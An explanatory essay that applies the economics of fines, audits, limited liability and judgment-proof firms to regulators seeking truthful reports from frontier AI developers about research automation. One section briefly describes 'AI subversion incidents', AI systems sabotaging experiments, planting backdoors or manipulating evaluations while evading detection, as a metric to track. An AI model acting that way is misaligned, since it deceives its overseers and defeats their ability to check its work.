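# Limited liability and judgment-proof firms: how far fines can deter AI developers from misreporting risk

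## Self-reported AI research automation and the threat of a fine

Limited liability means that shareholders lose no more than they invested when their company cannot pay its debts. A person or firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full sum for which a court holds, or could hold, it liable. Both limit how much a penalty can take, and a penalty capped in this way may be too small to deter the conduct it punishes.

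An old problem for firms that handle dangerous goods now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that what the public knows about the risks of these models comes mainly from the companies themselves. A regulator might want to know how far a developer has automated its own research, and the developer might prefer to play this down. The regulator can ask for reports, check some of them and fine a company for a misreport, meaning a knowingly false or misleading statement about a risk or a sign of risk. The two ceilings limit such an audit-and-fine scheme.

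### What AI research automation is, and why a regulator would ask about it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A laboratory may automate only part of the process, for example by asking a model for hypotheses, or it may let teams of AI systems carry out all of it. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote there that it had not reached that point.

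One reason for a regulator to care about automated AI research is that it could speed up progress so much that dangerous capabilities arrive before the defences against them. AI systems that improve the software used to develop AI help to produce more capable systems, which can make further improvements, and many copies can work in parallel around the clock while there is computing power to run them. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because its success is harder to measure. They leave the net effect open, since automation could also speed up defensive work, and a shortage of computing power could slow everything down.

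The other reason is oversight. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments than people can review, and people who no longer do the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code and receive fewer human review comments per line. Open-source projects are not frontier laboratories, and comment counts are a crude measure of understanding, but the same paper also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam admitting that he barely looks at raw code any more. However, AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's.

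### What an outsider can and cannot observe

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. An outsider could estimate a few of them, but the more informative ones require the developer's cooperation.

One measure of automation is how researchers spend their time. Software would monitor their screens and sort their activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI assistant and reviewing its output. A shift from writing code to directing and reviewing AI systems would be strong evidence of automation. Only the developer can collect such data, and its staff may well object.

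Compute distribution is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal use of its own models and serving customers. Growth in internal use relative to customer use suggests that models are doing more of the research. Developers track compute closely because they have to plan and pay for it. Outsiders can make a rough estimate from a company's spending but cannot work out the finer categories. Many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

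AI subversion incidents are cases in which a system tried to sabotage an experiment, plant a backdoor in production code or manipulate an evaluation. Even the developer knows of only some of these incidents, because a system that subverts its work may also evade detection. A low count could result from well-behaved models or from poor monitoring, and a company that reports too low a count may believe it is accurate.

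Headcount is easier to observe, since a regulator can estimate fairly well from sites such as LinkedIn how many researchers a company employs. But it is a poor guide to automation. It changes with budgets and labour markets, and it could hold steady or even rise for as long as some human task remains a bottleneck. A regulator that relied only on what it could observe on its own would therefore have some of the weakest evidence.

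Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for several of the sensitive metrics, including compute distribution and subversion incidents. They concede that the companies would collect most of the data, that outsiders would struggle to verify it, and that a company could understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

### The developers' own figures

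Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures without a regulator requiring it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The research organisation Epoch AI devised the scale behind this claim, and Raj explains it in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0 AI plays no part in a task, and at level 3 it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no person involved. More than 90% of Anthropic's research was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work was at level 5.

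According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic based the 26% figure on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, which it sorted into a tree of 542 task categories. Claude then analyzed how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. Anthropic therefore used its own product to measure that product's share of the work. Any systematic error in Claude's assessment of its own role would affect the whole index, though this does not mean the figure is too high or too low. Nobody without the internal records can repeat the exercise.

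In the same month, OpenAI announced in a post titled *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI has also published, by task length, how often its agents succeed and how often people have to intervene. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a count of interventions cannot show whether the researcher understood the code or only saw it fail. They add that neither company has named a level at which its metrics would trigger limits.

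METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier models, later worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. This is a separate question from how much of the work AI does. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the rate at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 times or by 3 times. On one benchmark index the estimate was 1.9 times, and other defensible analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

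Anthropic's own published figure had been 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the gap to newer models in its data that Anthropic had not released. In informal polls, staff put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The public has little basis for choosing among these numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

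### Low figures for the regulator, high figures for investors

The gain from misreporting is what a firm earns or saves when the regulator believes a false report. With AI research automation, the gain comes largely from avoiding restrictions. The regulator might otherwise order a pause. It might also require a minimum of human involvement in research, which Chan and colleagues mention as a possible rule. Bodkin and colleagues cite proposals to cap the computing power used for capabilities research and to make a company wait before it uses a new model for its own research. Each of these measures would slow a developer relative to its rivals. A firm that reports a low level of automation also gets fewer follow-up questions, which may be valuable in itself if the firm has other matters it would rather not discuss.

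Even a small understatement of how much AI research is automated can matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might automate nearly all of its research and still depend on people for one task, such as setting the direction. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

Thresholds have a similar effect. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the point where two years of past AI progress fit into a single year. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which Anthropic had shown to METR. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible.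 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. None of this proves a misreport, and Anthropic itself handed over the document that made the comparison possible. But the case suggests that a dispute over a misreport would be about whether a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2" fairly describes an estimate like 1.97.

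Investors give developers the opposite incentive, to report more automation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes the offering as possibly the largest of its kind ever. To investors, a company whose models help build better models looks likely to stay ahead. *Automation's Asymptote*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, says the pace of Anthropic's releases lends some credence to the idea of self-improvement. Chan and colleagues likewise expect companies to share strong results for marketing and recruitment, and to leave out weak ones.

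A developer that reports only in public has to give investors and the regulator the same figure. Confidential reporting removes that constraint, but it also lets the regulator easily compare the confidential report with what the company tells investors. This comparison is less informative if the rule doesn't specify a measure, because the company can then choose which to use. It could truthfully tell investors that its staff feel 12 times as productive and tell the regulator that its models improve 1.7 times as fast.

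### From a report to a collected fine

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to report each quarter the share of its research that AI systems lead, measured on a scale the law defines. One developer reports 15%, although its internal records show 40%.

The regulator receives the report along with several others and cannot examine them all in depth. It picks some at random and others on suspicion, perhaps because a former employee has complained or the company has boasted to investors. If it does not pick this report, it takes no further action.

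If it does pick this report, auditors have to examine the records. METR's study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, with some fifteen interviews, at one company that had invited them. An invited reviewer also depends on its host. Globaia writes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. An auditor facing a company that wants to hide something would need a legal right of access to the logs and the staff. It would also need to work quickly, because the facts change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, while METR was still at work.

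If the auditors find that the true figure is 40% and not the reported 15%, they must still show that the developer knew its report was false or misleading. The developer will answer that it read the definition differently or that its classifier made an honest mistake. This defence will often sound reasonable, because METR and Anthropic could only place a speed-up between 1.3 and 3, even though they were cooperating. The detection chance is the probability that a misreport is selected for audit, discovered and proven. It is lower than the share of reports audited, because some audits will miss the falsehood and others will find it but fail to prove that the developer knowingly misreported.

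Once the regulator has proof of misreporting, it or a court sets the fine, which cannot exceed the legal ceiling, the largest fine that the statute permits. The amount collected is also limited by the firm's collectable assets, meaning what a fine or an award of damages can in practice take from it. The threat of a fine deters a developer from lying only if the fine it expects to pay, allowing for the chance that it never pays, exceeds the gain from lying.

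### A fine for the lie and damages for the harm

Suppose a window cleaner runs his business as a company that owns a £12,000 van, has £8,000 in the bank and carries no insurance. Its ladder falls on a passer-by, and a court awards her £150,000. The company hands over its £20,000 and closes, leaving £130,000 unpaid. The company was judgment-proof because its assets could not cover the award. The cleaner loses what he put into the company, but limited liability protects his house and private savings unless the law gives the victim a separate claim against him personally.

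Limited liability and being judgment-proof often occur together, but neither requires the other. A student with no savings who knocks someone down on a bicycle is judgment-proof without the protection of a company, and a rich company can pay a court award in full even though its shareholders have limited liability. Being judgment-proof also depends on the size of the bill, so a window-cleaning company that couldn't pay a large award could still easily pay a £60 parking ticket.

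Now suppose the town asks window cleaners every year whether they have had their ladders inspected. The cleaner skips the inspection, saves £200 and answers yes. The town can fine his company £1,000 for the false answer. The company owes the town this money even if no ladder ever falls, and it can pay. It would owe damages to a victim only after an accident, and the amount would depend on the injury. If the town checks often enough, the fine can make lying unprofitable for a company that could never pay for the accident.

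The same may be true of a frontier developer, which might be able to pay a very large fine for a misreport but no more than a fraction of the harm that the misreport concealed. Whether a fine can make lying unprofitable is therefore a separate question from whether a firm can be made to bear the harm it risks. The comparison with the window cleaner fails in one respect, because his lie saved him £200, while a developer that avoids a pause in the months before a record share offering might gain billions. A fine large enough to cancel that gain could exceed the legal maximum or what the regulator is able to collect.

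## How the largest collectable fine sets the audit rate

Suppose a frontier developer would gain $3 billion if the regulator believed a false report. If the regulator catches one lie in ten and fines the developer $40 billion when it does, lying costs the developer $4 billion on average, more than it gains. With a $20 billion fine, the average cost falls to $2 billion, so lying is profitable. The regulator can make up for the smaller fine by catching more lies, but the audits this requires are expensive, whereas announcing a larger fine costs almost nothing.

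### Large fines in place of frequent audits

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the state should exploit this difference in cost. His article, *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker 1974), assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. If they are indifferent to risk, they respond only to the average punishment, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction. The state could then halve the chance and double the fine without changing the number of offences, and it would save on police, auditors and courts. By the same reasoning, the state should set an enormous fine and a chance of conviction close to zero.

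If a developer gains $3 billion by misreporting risk, a regulator gets the same deterrence from a $5 billion fine with a 60% chance of detection, a $50 billion fine with a 6% chance, or a $500 billion fine with a 0.6% chance. The last would need hardly any auditors, but it works only if the law permits a $500 billion fine and the developer can pay it. If the regulator can collect at most $50 billion, a 0.6% chance of detection makes the developer's average loss $300 million, a tenth of its gain. Becker's trade of larger fines for less detection therefore stops at the largest fine the regulator can collect, and beyond that the regulator can increase deterrence only by catching more lies.

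Becker himself noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, so a higher fine can make convictions harder to get. He also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, so a rare large fine deters them less than a frequent small one with the same expected value. A company willing to risk everything to be first might well behave this way.

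### The condition for a truthful report

Write b for the gain from misreporting, q for the detection chance and F for the fine that the regulator actually collects. A truthful report brings the developer nothing extra. A false one brings b, and with probability q it costs F. Lying does not pay on average if

q × F ≥ b

Becker quotes an older version of this rule from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that the evil of a punishment must exceed the advantage of the offence. The newer rule differs only in accounting for the chance that the offender goes unpunished.

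The largest possible F is the smaller of the legal ceiling L and the developer's collectable assets A, written min(L, A), so the regulator needs

q ≥ b / min(L, A)

Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, no amount of auditing can deter a lie that gains more than min(L, A).

The condition assumes that the developer cares only about its average result and that the regulator can no longer recover the gain by the time it catches the lie. It also assumes that a developer who is caught loses only the fine. If the developer also fears losing customers or staff, a smaller fine is enough to deter it.

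Suppose a developer with $50 billion in collectable assets can gain $3 billion by misreporting risk, and the law doesn't cap the fine below $50 billion. The chance of detection must then be at least 3/50, or 6%, to deter it. If the law caps the fine at $1 billion, the required chance rises to 300%, which is impossible. Even a regulator that caught every lie would take only $1 billion from a company that had made $3 billion by lying. The developer's wealth is irrelevant here because the regulator can't collect the other $49 billion.

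A bigger gain can defeat the scheme even without a legal ceiling. If the lie is worth $60 billion to the same developer, a fine that takes everything else it owns still leaves it $10 billion ahead, so deterrence fails even if the regulator catches every lie. This changes if the regulator can seize the gain itself. A developer that lies and gets caught then loses $110 billion, its original $50 billion and the $60 billion it made, and the condition becomes

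q × (A + b) ≥ b

The detection chance must now be at least 60/110, or about 55%. Seizure would also help under the $1 billion ceiling, provided the law counts it separately from the fine. The developer would then lose $4 billion when caught, so it would have no reason to lie for $3 billion if the detection chance were 75% or more.

If a court seizes the whole gain from a false report and adds any fine at all, a company caught lying ends up worse off than if it had told the truth, so some detection chance below 100% is always enough to deter it. But the gain has to be something a court can take. If the false report averted a pause, much of the gain may be a lead of several months over competitors. The company may also have paid the money out to shareholders before the auditors finished.

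Poorer developers need more auditing to deter a lie that brings the same gain. If a developer has $5 billion in collectable assets, a lie worth $3 billion must have a 60% chance of being detected, ten times as high as before. Large companies' greater ability to pay is therefore a reason to watch them less, though a regulator may still be right to watch them most closely if they gain more from lying. Differences in wealth also complicate Becker's case for the highest possible fine. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, showed that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below the wealth of most people.

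A low chance of detection and a low limit on collectable fines both reduce what a developer expects to pay for misreporting, but in different ways. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) draws this distinction for accident law. An injurer who may escape the courts expects to pay a percentage of the harm, while one who cannot pay in full pays only up to a cap. A regulator that catches one liar in five can compensate by charging five times as much, but a larger fine adds no deterrence if the original fine already takes everything the developer can pay.

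### What the detection chance consists of

A detection chance of 6% sounds easy to achieve, but it is the product of three separate chances:

q = chance of audit × chance of discovery × chance of proof

Suppose an audit of a false report has a 60% chance of finding the falsehood (the chance of discovery), and the regulator then has a 20% chance of showing that the developer knew the report was false (the chance of proof). Auditing every report would give a detection chance of only 12%, and the regulator would have to audit half of all reports to reach 6%.

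The less a regulator can collect from a firm, the more reports it must audit. In the same example, if it can collect $50 billion, it must audit 50% of reports to deter a lie that gains the firm $3 billion. If it can collect $30 billion, it must audit 83%. Below $25 billion, even auditing every report would not deter the lie, although the largest possible fine could still be several times the gain. Deterring a lie worth $60 billion would take a 55% chance of detection if the regulator can also seize the gain, but auditing every report gives only a 12% chance.

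Proof of knowledge is likely to be the weakest of the three, since a developer can blame a wrong figure on its reading of the metric's definition. The vaguer the definition, the more false reports look like honest readings of it, so a developer that lied can escape a fine even when the regulator audits every report and sees all the records.

Some tax theory suggests that uncertainty can help the regulator. In *Randomness in tax enforcement*, Scotchmer and Slemrod (1989) found that taxpayers in most versions of their model report more income when they are less sure how much an auditor would assess. A developer that could not predict how an auditor would classify its research might likewise report a higher figure to be safe. However, uncertainty about the auditor's assessment helps much less where the regulator must also prove that the developer lied knowingly, because the developer can then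 argue in its defence that the right figure was unclear.

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, derives a similar condition for when a professional who works with AI, such as a radiologist or a software developer, can credibly promise in a contract to pay for mistakes. The chance of proving fault, multiplied by the largest sum the client could recover, must at least equal the client's loss. That sum is the smallest of what contract doctrine will enforce, what the professional can pay and what the law otherwise allows. The condition held in only two of the ten combinations of occupation and common-law setting he examined. In British radiology the limit was what the provider could pay, and the expected recovery fell short, at 2.8 for every 3 of loss.

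Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, calibrated his model from published figures and did not estimate the effects of actual laws. He recommends making fault easier to prove when a promise to pay more is impossible or unenforceable, using logs, audit trails and agreed criteria for acceptable work. This advice seems sound for regulators too. In the example above, raising the chance of proof from 20% to 60% would cut the necessary audit rate from one report in two to one in six. A regulator could try this by defining the metric in detail and requiring each developer to file its method and keep the underlying records.

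### Fines for honest mistakes

A law could also drop the requirement of knowledge and fine every report that turns out to be wrong. This would raise the detection chance, but the regulator would then fine developers that had made an honest mistake. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain why this weakens deterrence as well as being hard on the innocent. A developer compares what it expects to pay if it lies with what it expects to pay if it doesn't. If an honest report ends in a fine with probability e, the condition becomes

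(q − e) × F ≥ b

Suppose honest developers face a 1% chance of a $50 billion fine. A 6% chance of detection no longer deters a lie worth $3 billion to the developer, because telling the truth reduces the chance of a fine by only five percentage points. The regulator now needs a 7% chance of detection, and an honest developer loses an average of $500 million in fines per report.

A smaller fine does not necessarily reduce the average loss to honest developers. If the fine is cut to $10 billion, the gap between a liar's chance of being fined and an honest firm's must grow from six percentage points to thirty. If the regulator does this by auditing five times as often with the same accuracy, it will also make five times as many mistakes. An honest developer then faces a 5% chance of losing $10 billion, which again averages $500 million.

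The main argument against very large fines is that they concentrate the loss from mistakes. A company with $50 billion would survive a mistaken $10 billion fine but not a mistaken $50 billion one. Polinsky and Shavell note that if people dislike risk, the possibility of mistakes generally lowers the optimal fine. They add that mistaken fines discourage useful activity and lead people to take excessive precautions against being wrongly found at fault. A developer might overstate its automation to be safe, or overwhelm the regulator with caveats. Judges' reluctance, which worried Becker, would presumably be greatest when the fine would destroy a company that might have made an honest error.

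More accurate audits avoid this trade-off. They raise q and lower e, so the regulator can deter the same lie with a smaller fine, fewer audits or both.

### The harm and the audit budget

The condition does not include the harm H, because a developer deciding whether to lie compares its own gain with its own expected fine, and neither depends on how many people the concealed risk might hurt. Deterring a lie that gains the developer $3 billion requires the same chance of detection whether the lie hides a $100 million risk or a $1 trillion one.

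Other models of enforcement base the fine on the harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the standard formula, in which the best fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. These models aim for a fine that lets someone profit from a harmful act only if he gains more from it than others lose. With a harm of $1 trillion and a 6% chance of detection, the formula gives a fine of nearly $17 trillion. But a regulator has little reason to let a developer lie whenever the lie is valuable enough. It wants a true report, and if the developer would gain $3 billion by lying, a fine of only $50 billion is enough at the same chance of detection.

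Polinsky and Shavell also compare penalties for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, with penalties for the resulting spill. Most substandard tanks never leak, so the expected harm from using one is less than the harm from a spill. The penalty for the act can therefore be smaller, and an offender with limited assets is more likely to be able to pay it. A fine for a false report is also a penalty for an act. Shavell's accident model covers a firm that would be liable for the spill but couldn't pay for it.

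The size of the harm does affect how much auditing is worth buying. Suppose an audit programme costs $200 million a year and is just sufficient to make a developer report truthfully. Suppose also that a true report lets the regulator remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and that the developer faces the same fine and the same chance of detection however large the disaster would be. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the programme prevents an expected loss of $1 billion and is well worth its cost. If it would cost $50 billion, the expected loss is only $50 million, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

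Because enforcement costs money, Polinsky and Shavell find that the best policy usually leaves some offences undeterred. They assume that offenders' gains differ, so each extra audit deters a few more of them. But if there is only one developer, with a known gain, and deterring it takes a 6% chance of detection, a 5% chance achieves nothing. A regulator of a handful of frontier developers is closer to this situation, so spending half of an adequate audit budget could achieve almost nothing.

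### Bigger lies at no extra cost

If a small lie already carries the maximum fine, the fine can't be any higher for a large one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a thief who loses his hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the incentive to choose a lesser offence because a worse one brings a worse expected punishment.

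Suppose a developer whose true level of automation is 40% would gain $3 billion by reporting 30% and $8 billion by reporting 10%. The regulator has a 6% chance of detecting either lie and can collect at most $50 billion. If it fines both lies the maximum, the expected fine for each is $3 billion. On average, the developer would break even by reporting 30% and gain $5 billion by reporting 10%, so if it lies, it has an incentive to report 10%.

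Reducing the fine for the smaller lie would create a difference between the two fines, but at a detection chance of 6% it would also make the smaller lie profitable. Polinsky and Shavell make the general point that discouraging the worse offence may require setting the penalty for the lesser one too low to deter anyone. Raising the detection chance to 16% solves the problem, because the maximum fine then deters the $8 billion lie and a fine of about $19 billion is enough to deter the smaller one.

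The regulator can investigate large discrepancies harder instead of raising the detection chance equally for every report. A large lie may also be easier to discover and prove. If auditors find 40%, a company that reported 30% can plausibly blame its definitions, but this is much harder for a company that reported 10%.

A single audit may also uncover several kinds of falsehood, such as false reports about computing power, AI subversion incidents and the share of research that AI leads. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when the same enforcement effort covers many offences, fines should rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the most harmful offences. This differs from Becker's simple advice because the regulator can no longer choose a separate chance of detection for each offence.

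Repeated lies raise the same difficulty. Stigler points out that the chance of at least one conviction grows with the number of offences. If the regulator has an independent 6% chance of catching each lie, it has about a 39% chance of catching at least one when a developer lies in eight successive quarterly reports. But if the regulator instead examines all eight reports in a single audit after two years, it can collect at most the developer's $50 billion, even if the legal ceiling applies to each report and so allows eight fines. If each lie gained $3 billion, the total gain is $24 billion, and the audit must have a 48% chance of proving the case to deter the lies. A company that has already told one lie serious enough to bankrupt it also has little more to lose in fines by telling another or deleting the logs.

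### Which reports to check

When fines are limited, the regulator needs to get as much as it can out of each audit. Much of the theory on this goes back to Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, in which one party can learn the truth about another only by paying for an inspection. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies the case where someone, such as a tax collector or a bandit, demands money from people whose wealth is unknown and who cannot pay more than they own.

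In one example, half the people own 1 unit, a quarter own 2 and a quarter own 3, and an audit costs 1. Each person reports his wealth. To raise the most money after audit costs, the collector should audit 60% of those who report 1, 20% of those who report 2 and none who report 3. Someone with 3 units who reports honestly pays 2.2 and keeps 0.8. If he reports only 1, he pays 1 and has a 40% chance of avoiding an audit and keeping the other 2. If he is audited, he loses everything. He therefore keeps 0.8 on average, so he gains nothing by lying.

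The collector audits low reports most because people with more money would like to send them. Nobody with less than 3 would claim to own 3, so there is no need to check that report. A regulator of AI research automation should likewise check reports of low automation most often, since those are the tempting ones to send, and need not check reports of a level high enough to bring the strictest rules. Selecting reports at random within each group also helps, because the collector in the example gets honest answers from everyone while auditing only some of them.

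Border and Sobel also found that under an efficient scheme, an audit never leaves a truthful person worse off and often leaves him better off. In the example, someone who reports 2 must hand over all of it, but gets it all back if an audit confirms his report. A liar who sends the same report gets no refund, so the refund widens the gap between what honest people and liars end up with, without increasing the fine. Border and Sobel report that honest people who dislike risk also prefer to be audited, a case that Mookherjee and Png studied in more detail.

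A regulator could apply this with a refundable levy. Every developer that reports little automation would pay the levy, and the regulator would return it after an audit confirmed the report. Suppose an audit always establishes the truth. If the law caps fines at $1 billion and the gain from lying is $3 billion, a levy of $5 billion with a 50% audit rate is enough, because a liar who is audited loses a $5 billion refund and pays a $1 billion fine. If the law permits the levy, this gets around the legal cap on fines, but not the limit on collectable assets, because the same company has to pay both the levy and the fine.

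The scheme would also be harsh, because an honest developer that the regulator did not audit would lose $5 billion. Border and Sobel acknowledge a similar result in their model, where the poorest people lose everything they own if the collector audits anyone at all. But their collector wants revenue, whereas a safety regulator wants accurate reports. The regulator could audit every developer and charge a $2 billion levy, which it would refund to the honest ones. This is conceivable because there are few frontier developers.

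Rewards need a limit just as fines do. Border and Sobel show that without one, the collector in their example would always do better with a larger reward and a smaller chance of an audit. This is Becker's argument applied to rewards instead of fines. It fails for a similar reason, as nobody would believe a promise of an unlimited reward.

The regulator must also stick to its audit plan. If the scheme works, every developer tells the truth, and the regulator can predict that its audits will find no lies and oblige it to pay refunds. It will then be tempted to cancel the audits, and developers that foresee this will start to lie. Border and Sobel suggest that the bandits in their model could set up a bureaucracy with incentives to follow the announced rule. A regulator is already a bureaucracy, but it may still need a statutory minimum number of audits to protect it from budget cuts after several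 years of finding no lies.

Border and Sobel assume that an audit always reveals the truth. They note that other economists, including Baron and Besanko in 1984, have modelled audits that can fail. Imperfect audits are the more realistic assumption for AI research. Checking the most tempting reports still makes sense, but liars whom the auditors miss also get the refund, which makes the levy less effective.

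The regulator can also reduce what a developer gains by lying. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies an authority that divides something valuable among several applicants based on their reports and can check only some of them. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to what the applicants receive. A developer's gain from misreporting likewise depends partly on the regulator's rules. If a developer faces a pause at 40% automation and nothing at 39%, understating automation by one percentage point can be worth billions. If restrictions tighten gradually, each small understatement gains less, so the regulator needs a lower chance of detection to deter it.

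The timing of audits also matters. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* considers taxpayers who start with a low income and at some random point move permanently to a high one. Under the best rule, the tax authority does not audit low reports at first, but starts random audits once a taxpayer's low reports have continued beyond a certain time. AI research automation also tends to rise and stay high. A developer that reports 15% for one quarter may well be telling the truth, but if it still reports 15% two years later, while its competitors report 50%, that would be a good reason to audit it.

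### Discounts for owning up

A regulator can also offer a lower fine to a developer that corrects a false report before an audit begins. Similar questions arise with self-reporting by polluters, the subject of a 1993 article by Arun Malik cited in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005).

The developer in the earlier example gains $3 billion by lying and faces a 6% chance of being caught and fined $50 billion, so it expects to pay $3 billion if it keeps quiet. If the regulator offers to settle for just under $3 billion in exchange for a confession, a developer that dislikes risk will accept, since it avoids a small chance of ruin. The regulator saves the cost of an investigation and collects a sum that the company can pay.

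The discount must not be much larger than this. If confessing costs only $1 billion, a developer can lie, gain the $3 billion and then confess at a profit. The regulator can offer a larger discount to a developer that discovers an honest mistake, because that developer had no plan to exploit the discount. But the regulator then has to distinguish honest mistakes from lies, which brings back the problem of proving what the company knew.

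The offer can become more attractive after the developer has lied. If an employee resigns and threatens to go to the regulator, the developer may now put its chance of being caught at 50%, which makes a $3 billion settlement much cheaper than the expected fine of $25 billion. But the discount doesn't make up for a maximum fine that is too low. If the maximum is $1 billion and the chance of detection is 6%, a developer that stays silent pays $60 million on average. It will therefore pay no more than about that to confess, and it still keeps almost all of the $3 billion.

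## Why a firm that cannot pay for the harm takes too little care

A fine for misreporting only has to outweigh what the developer gains by lying. Damages for a disaster have to do more, because they are meant to make the developer treat other people's losses as its own. A developer that could pay only a small part of those losses will consider only that part when deciding how much care to take.

Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) is an early economic analysis of this problem. Most later work builds on the model in Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell starts from the point that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because he loses everything either way. In the same way, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

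### Care under strict liability

Care is spending or restraint that lowers the chance of harm. Write x for the cost of care and p(x) for the chance of a disaster, which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the last. Society bears both the cost of care and the harm H, so the best level of care minimises

x + p(x) × H

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. But it cannot pay more than its collectable assets A. If A is less than H, the firm therefore minimises

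x + p(x) × A

Suppose the harm would be $5,000 billion and p(x) = 0.02/(1 + x), with x in billions of dollars. A developer that takes no care then has a 2% chance of causing the disaster. Spending $1 billion on care halves the chance to 1%, and spending $9 billion cuts it to 0.2%. At $9 billion, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, so this is the best level. The total cost to society is then $19 billion, with $9 billion spent on care and $10 billion of expected harm remaining.

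Now suppose the developer has $200 billion in collectable assets. It spends $1 billion on care, because another dollar of care would reduce the damages it expects to pay by less than a dollar. The chance of disaster is then 1%, five times what it should be. The developer's own expected cost is only $3 billion ($1 billion of care plus a 1% chance of losing $200 billion). Other people bear an uncompensated expected loss of $48 billion.

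Spending on care rises slowly with wealth. A developer with $50 billion or less would spend nothing. One with $800 billion would spend $3 billion, which still leaves a 0.5% chance of disaster, and only one with the full $5,000 billion would spend $9 billion. Shavell proved the general result that the poorest firms take no care and the others take more care the more they own.

Shavell also pointed out that such firms take up activities they should avoid altogether. In the example, the project is worth its risks only if its benefits exceed $19 billion, but the developer goes ahead if it gains more than $3 billion. If it gains $4 billion, it comes out $1 billion ahead on average and leaves everyone else with the expected loss of $48 billion. This comparison leaves out benefits to customers and the public that the developer cannot charge for. If large enough, those benefits could justify the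 project, but they would not make the developer more careful.

### Why negligence does better

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less than the required care. Suppose the courts require a developer to spend $9 billion on care. A developer that spends this much owes nothing even if the disaster happens, while one that spends less faces the same liability as it would under strict liability.

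The developer with $200 billion ignores the rule, because obeying costs $9 billion and disobeying costs $3 billion. Disobeying costs more as a firm grows richer. For a developer with $1,250 billion, it costs $9 billion, which is $4 billion of care plus an expected loss of $5 billion from a 0.4% chance of losing everything. Developers with at least that much obey. Assets equal to a quarter of the harm are therefore enough for a firm to take full care, whereas under strict liability the same firm would spend only $4 billion on care.

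The difference arises because extra care under strict liability only makes a payment less likely, while sufficient care under negligence rules it out. Shavell calls this the sharpness of the incentive and credits Summers with analysing it. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) describes it in terms of subsidies. A careless firm that cannot pay in full is implicitly subsidised by its victims, who bear the unpaid part of the harm. Negligence offsets this by also subsidising careful firms, which do not have to compensate their victims.

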